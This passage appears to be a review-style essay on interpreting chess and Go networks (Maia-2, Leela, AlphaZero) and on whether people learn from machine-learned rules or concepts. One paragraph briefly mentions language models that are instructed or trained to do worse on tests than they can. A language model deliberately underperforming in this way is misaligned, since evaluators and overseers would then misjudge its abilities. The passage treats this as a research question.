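For the two rows on amplified features, they left the output layer unchanged and steered the network instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Maia-2's activations, found the features that best matched each concept and multiplied them by a factor between 2 and 20. Amplifying random features, with settings chosen the same way, added only 1.9 percentage points, so the improvement from the matching features didn't come merely from disturbing the network. Probe accuracy changed by less than one point on average, so steering had hardly altered the information the probes could read.

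A new output layer can choose a good move that the original layer doesn't. For example, suppose *t* is 1 when a piece is under attack, and *s* is 1 at a high rating setting and −1 at a low one. The original layer scores the rescuing move as *t* + 2*s* and another move as 0. When the piece is under attack, the rescue scores 3 at the high setting, so the layer chooses it, but −1 at the low setting, so the layer chooses the other move. A new layer that scores the rescue as *t* alone chooses it at both settings.

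### Revealing skill or adding it

The new layer in this example has learned that an attacked piece is worth rescuing. Any training makes it hard to tell whether such knowledge was already there. If a beginner solves more puzzles after a week of lessons, the lessons may have taught him the solutions, so his improvement doesn't show that he knew them all along.

Jiao and colleagues have two good replies. First, a single linear layer can only combine the numbers it receives, so it can't search for a move or discover a threat that isn't already encoded in those numbers. Second, the layers trained only on activations from the highest setting still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at low ratings, so what they learned also applies to the network's activations when it imitates a beginner.

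The choice of positions is a more serious problem. For the concept of a threatened piece on e5, Jiao and colleagues used only positions in which the best move deals with that threat and the move chosen at the lowest setting ignores it. An output layer trained on these positions could improve just by raising the scores of all moves that rescue the piece on e5. The experimenters would then have given the network part of the answer by showing it which problem to solve. Layers trained on one concept also did worse than the unchanged network on other concepts at most of the ratings. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the training had not made the layers stronger in general. That is a fair reading, but the result is also consistent with the layers having learned only to favor moves that rescue the piece on e5.

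A narrow habit can't explain everything, because there may be several ways to save a piece and the new layers usually found the best one. Their blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. Two further tests would help separate the explanations. Training the same output layers on a network with random weights would show how much the training can achieve by itself. The second test would include positions in which the piece on e5 is under attack but the best move is elsewhere.

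The 14.4% figure comes only from positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting, so it doesn't measure how often Maia-2 finds good moves when it imitates weak players in ordinary games.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that better moves can be recovered from Maia-2's activations at low rating settings. This result doesn't identify which part of the model normally makes it play worse, and they don't claim that the rating setting changes only how the model uses information.

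### Which layers a higher rating uses

The rating setting also changes how a network arrives at a move that it plays at every setting. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied forks of the king and queen in a version of Maia-3 with eight layers of 16 attention heads. He removed the heads one at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much each removal changed the score of the forking move. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

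average depth = Σ (layer × size of effect) / Σ size of effect

Suppose one head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2. The average depth is (1.2 + 1.0)/0.8, or 2.75. If the deeper head's effect grows to 0.6, the average becomes 3.5, even though the shallow head's effect has not changed.

Litman found this pattern in the network. In 368 positions where a knight fork was its first choice at every rating, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount across this range, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks. One of these two seems to connect a valuable piece with squares from which a knight could attack it and another piece at once.

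Blunders became less likely as the rating rose, but the heads that affected their scores were also deeper on average, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so the shift isn't just a sign of growing confidence in a good move. The logit lens similarly showed the fork reaching 75% of its final score in a later layer at higher ratings. Litman points out that the lens detects only information in a form the output layer can use, so an earlier layer may have represented the fork in some other way.

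These results fit Jiao and colleagues' account, since the deeper heads could be using facts about the position that are available at every rating. The comparison is loose, because Maia-2 has a different design and Litman did not test whether his network represents the same concepts at each rating. Litman also compares the shift with van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that experienced players plan further ahead. That parallel is weak because a layer is a stage of calculation, and using a deeper one doesn't mean considering a later move on the board.

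### Judging a program by its play

In these experiments, a small change in conditions could turn a failure into a success. Leela's network fails a forgotten puzzle on its own but usually solves it with a short search. Maia-2 blunders at one rating setting and finds the best move at another with the same weights. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information needed to do better. To find out what a program could do, an evaluator should test it at different settings, with different amounts of search and, if possible, after limited retraining.

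A network's internal representations can be just as misleading about the moves it will play. An investigator who found the winning continuation in Leela's activations and the right move at layer 12 would have predicted that the network would play it. To predict the actual move, she would also have needed to know what the later layers compute. Someone choosing an opponent or an engine cares about the moves it plays, so a checkmate that the network represents but doesn't play is no help to them.

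Jiao and colleagues connect their result to language models, which people can instruct or train to do worse on a test than they could. They add that their result with Maia-2 doesn't show that language models work the same way or that a weak answer is deliberate concealment. Maia-2 plays badly at low settings because its training rewarded it for accurately imitating bad moves.

### Looking for the same gap in a person

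A strong player can easily create a gap like Maia-2's on purpose. A teacher who lets a pupil win may see the best move and play another. If she writes down both moves before playing, an observer has good evidence that she knew more than her play showed.

A gap like Leela's, in which a player finds the right move and then unintentionally loses it, would be much harder to establish in humans. Many of the weaker players given De Groot's position A never mentioned the winning bishop capture. The protocols don't show whether they never thought of it or whether a general reluctance to part with the bishop ruled it out before they could mention it.

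An experimenter could make the same comparison of values with a human player. She would ask him to choose a move in position A, then show him the positions after the capture and after his own move, mixed in with unrelated ones, and ask who is winning in each. If he judged correctly that the capture wins, he would resemble Leela's network, which recognises many of its missed wins one move later. This would show only that he could recognise the result, since he might not have considered the capture when he chose his move.

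Telling players to take more risks is a rough equivalent of steering. If more of them then found the capture, caution might have been holding them back, but the instruction might also have made them examine moves they had never considered. With Leela, the researchers could see that the solution was in the middle layers before they intervened. No current brain recording can identify a person's provisional move this way, so the experimenter would have to rely on what the player says and does.

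## Whether people can learn from what inspection finds

Another way to test an explanation of a program is to have people study it and see whether they play better afterwards. Donald Michie, who proposed the human window, included such a test in his 1988 criteria for machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates these criteria. A program meets the weak criterion if it performs better as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches a person what it has learned, and that person then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

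AlphaZero meets the weak criterion, and ID3, which produces decision trees, meets the strong one. Testing the ultra-strong criterion requires a comparison with people who get the same data without an explanation, since a pupil who studies twenty positions with a program's comments may improve because of the positions rather than the comments.

### Reading rules that a program has learned

Muggleton and colleagues believe they were the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning. Their experiment used made-up chemical substances instead of a game. The 43 participants, cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, got facts about the substances and examples of a relation called "exothermic". The problem was a disguised family tree, and "exothermic" stood for "grandparent". Substance A had this relation to substance B if A was linked to a third substance that was linked to B. There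 were two kinds of link, like "father" and "mother", so the full definition took four rules. A program called Metagol learned these rules from the examples.

One group of 22 students first tried to work out the definition for themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and one of them was right. The group took a test of seven questions, read Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 students did an unrelated task before they read the rules and took the test. Without the student who had found the definition, the averages were:

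| Group | Had seen | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First (21 students) | Examples only | 1.76 |
| First, tested again | Metagol's rules | 5.24 |
| Second (21 students) | Metagol's rules | 4.33 |

The second group had no earlier test to practise on and still did much better than the first group had done from examples, so practice doesn't explain the gain. But the score of 1.76 is suspiciously low. Five of the seven questions asked only whether the relation held between two substances, and guessing on those would give an average of 2.5. Many students probably chose not to guess. The rules still helped when compared with that 2.5 average, but by less than the table suggests.

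In an earlier experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students short programs that defined family relations, and asked them to name each program and answer questions about it. Students who recognised what a program defined also answered more questions correctly. Length was a poor guide to difficulty. "Great-grandparent" took up to eight rules and "ancestor" no more than four, but 54 students named the first correctly and only 32 the second. The definition of "ancestor" refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent or a parent of an ancestor), so a reader has to apply it repeatedly.

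### Explanations that make people play worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) applied the test to noughts and crosses in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Many people already play the game well, so the study used a disguised version called the Island Game. Two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all the territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. These combinations correspond to the lines on a noughts-and-crosses board, so the same strategy wins, but players are less likely to recognise the game.

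Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, studied nine training positions, and then chose moves in 15 more, which were rotated or reflected versions of the first set. In every training position, participants picked one of two moves and found out which was correct. One group also saw an explanation, in words and pictures, based on rules learned by a program called MIPlain. Both groups had the same examples and answers, as Michie's criterion requires.

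MIPlain's rules use pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can't win at once and can block only one pair. To win in three, the player makes a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and then follows the rule for a win in two. An earlier program, MIGO, learned rules that don't mention pairs. Its rule for a win in two amounts to making a move after which no reply can stop the player from winning on the next turn. That rule is also correct, but anyone who follows it has to check every reply.

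Ai and colleagues found that people who studied short rules that were easy to carry out did significantly better than people who taught themselves. When the rules were too complex, people who studied them did significantly worse than people who had no explanation. A correct explanation can therefore make people do worse, perhaps because a player who half remembers a complicated rule would do better by looking at the board.

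The theory that Ai and colleagues propose is a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first concerns the number of possible sets of rules among which a learner has to find the right one:

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here *m* is the number of templates that a rule can follow, *p* is the number of terms it can use, *j* is the most conditions a rule can have, and *n* is the most rules that everyone in the group can take in. With four templates, three terms and two conditions, there are 4 × 3³, or 108, possible single rules and about 1.26 million sets of three rules. The theory predicts harm when the program's rules come from a larger set of possibilities than B.

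The second limit is the work of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues estimate it by counting the symbols a person has to handle to reach an answer. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. An explanation should help only if applying it takes less work than working out the move from the basic rules of the game. MIPlain's rules take less work than MIGO's for wins in two or three moves. For a win in one move they take the same amount, so the theory predicts that MIPlain's explanation won't help there.

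The second limit is easier to test because a researcher can calculate the costs in advance. The first depends on *n*, which varies from group to group. Ai and colleagues treat rules as too complex if participants can't recall them fully, which makes it hard to test the formula separately from the result it is supposed to predict.

### Finding concepts that people don't have

AlphaZero's network contains no written rules that a player could study. McGrath and colleagues had probed it for concepts that people already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the journal version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

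They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something that the program learned late. In each one, AlphaZero's search produced a line of play that it chose and others that it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that the chosen line contained more of some concept, and that the concept was a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a vector **v** with as few large entries as possible:

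minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

The activations after *t* moves are **z**ₜ⁺ in the chosen line and **z**ₜ⁻ in a rejected line. Suppose a layer has only two activations, 5 and 2 in the chosen line and 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) meets the condition because 5 is greater than 3, and (0, 1) doesn't because 2 is less than 4. Each further step adds a condition, as does each rejected line, including lines that branch off only after a few moves. A vector of zeros would satisfy all the conditions as written, so a working version needs a margin or some other way to exclude it. The inequality can be reversed for plans meant to avoid something.

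This method uses AlphaZero's own preference between two lines in place of the human labels a probe needs, so nobody knows what a vector represents when the calculation ends. It may represent a familiar idea such as an active rook, or apply only to the position it came from.

Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters. The first kept only vectors that could help teach another network. For each vector, they collected positions, which they call prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter eliminated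 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions of either kind:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

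They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

The filter is a reasonable way to avoid arguing about whether an idea is new, but it measures what appears in games, which is narrower than what people know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely play it because opponents avoid the positions that call for it. The plan would then seldom appear in the games, and the filter could classify it as new.

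### Four grandmasters

The players who took part were four grandmasters with current or former world championship titles. Each got three or four concepts, with no names or descriptions attached, and nearly all the concepts came with four puzzles before study and four after. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move. In the second, they went through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play beside them. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues had divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal article gives the counts behind the percentages in the 2023 version:

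| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. (The article gives that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 rather than the printed 7 out of 15.) After study, the players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

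Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This error is too small for their counts. The 13 changes add up to 11 puzzles, with eight increases, three zeros and two decreases, which gives a standard error of at least 0.3 on the usual calculation. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but chance is a much more plausible explanation than the published error implies. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

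The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the small numbers. A player who has just seen AlphaZero reject the natural move in a dozen puzzles will expect it to do so in the next dozen. They could score better by looking for odd moves in general, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious, so studying the puzzles should affect them less than it would weaker players. That is plausible, but one of these players began with no correct answers out of 12, so even a general hint could have raised that player's score.

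When the student was a network, the researchers had dealt with the same problem by training a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the researchers could have run a similar check with people by also giving each player puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. If a player improved as much on those puzzles as on his own, he would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

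### Examples in place of a stated rule

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, and in its main line retreated to e3 after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the final position if Black's pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't.

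Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move to d2. Its ideas include a later pawn sacrifice on b4, close to White's king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four new ones after study.

It's hard to say what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term aims, often by placing pieces better. That description would cover a large share of good chess. They acknowledge that it may miss the concept's depth and that the link between the examples isn't obvious. They also calculated how the concept relates to concepts people have named, and found connections to space and to recapturing pieces, which are just as broad.

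Teaching by example is common in chess coaching, and it spared the researchers from having to write an explanation that might have been wrong. Michie had also argued that experts often can't state their own rules. But teaching this way makes the result hard to interpret. The students who read short programs about family relations could show that they understood a program by naming the relation it defined, and a wrong name, such as "grandson" for "grandparent", showed what they had misunderstood. The AlphaZero puzzles have no written explanation to compare with a grandmaster's account. A player could learn something useful from AlphaZero's lines that has little to do with the vector used to select the puzzles.

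The players commented on what they saw. One wrote that the queen move to d2 stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and prepares for the advance on b4, an idea he called "not natural". He explained clearly what the move achieves but named no general idea that he could apply to the puzzle with the bishop.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have learned from programs on a much larger scale, without anyone looking inside a network. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that seemed to break long-standing traditions. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move, move 37 of the second game.

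The review *Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine based on the new methods became available. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the rise levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

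The timing suggests that watching AlphaGo's games wasn't enough. Players had been able to study the games against Lee for most of a year, with no clear effect on the average quality of their moves. With an engine of their own, they could enter any position, try the move they would have played and see how the program answered. Schut and colleagues didn't offer their grandmasters this option, but suggest it for later studies.

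Better play after 2017 could have had other causes, such as new interest in Go after the match. Shin and colleagues compared Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the engine, with peers who did. The review reports that only the peers improved significantly. Army service may have affected players' practice in other ways too, but this comparison is still better evidence that the program caused the improvement than a comparison of dates alone. The AlphaZero study had no comparison group of this kind.

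The players may have just been copying. *Hybrid social learning* reports that people's moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests copying as a possible explanation. A professional can memorise an engine's opening moves and play them well without knowing why they are good. This would raise the measured quality of the professional's decisions for as long as the game followed the memorised moves.

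In a later study, Shin and colleagues found that players' decisions became both better and more novel, and that the two changes went together. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also cites their finding of a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021. Novelty alone doesn't rule out copying, because a move can be new to human Go and still come straight from an engine that the player consulted at home. A new move is evidence of understanding only if the player hadn't prepared for the position, and game records don't usually show what a player had prepared.

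### Better play and the program's reasons

A student who correctly applies Metagol's rules to new cases is following the program's method, because the rules are the program. Go players had only an engine's moves and evaluations to learn from. They may have worked out good reasons for the moves, but their results don't show that the engine's network computes anything similar.

The AlphaZero study falls between these cases. Its puzzles came from the network's activations, and the lines that the grandmasters studied came from AlphaZero's search. But neither filter tested whether AlphaZero's choice depends on the concept vector, as patching or steering might have done. The vector separates lines that AlphaZero prefers from lines that it rejects, but it could do so by tracking something that only correlates with the reason for the preference. A grandmaster who learned the concept perfectly might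 therefore have learned to predict AlphaZero's preferences reliably without learning the basis for them. That could still be useful to a grandmaster who wants to play better chess.

Improvement is therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes the program accurately. A failure to improve doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. In the experiments by Ai and colleagues, the rules that harmed players were accurate, but people couldn't use them.

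A harder test would include positions in which the lesson doesn't apply. Every puzzle in the third phase illustrated a concept the player had just studied, so applying it always gave the right move. Suppose some of the puzzles looked like the one with the bishop, but Black's king was safe even with the pawn on h6. A player who had learned only to provoke the pawn would still do so, while one who understood why provoking it had helped would move the bishop straight to e3. An experimenter could test a Go professional similarly, by moving one distant stone so that the engine's new opening move no longer works and seeing whether the professional still plays it.
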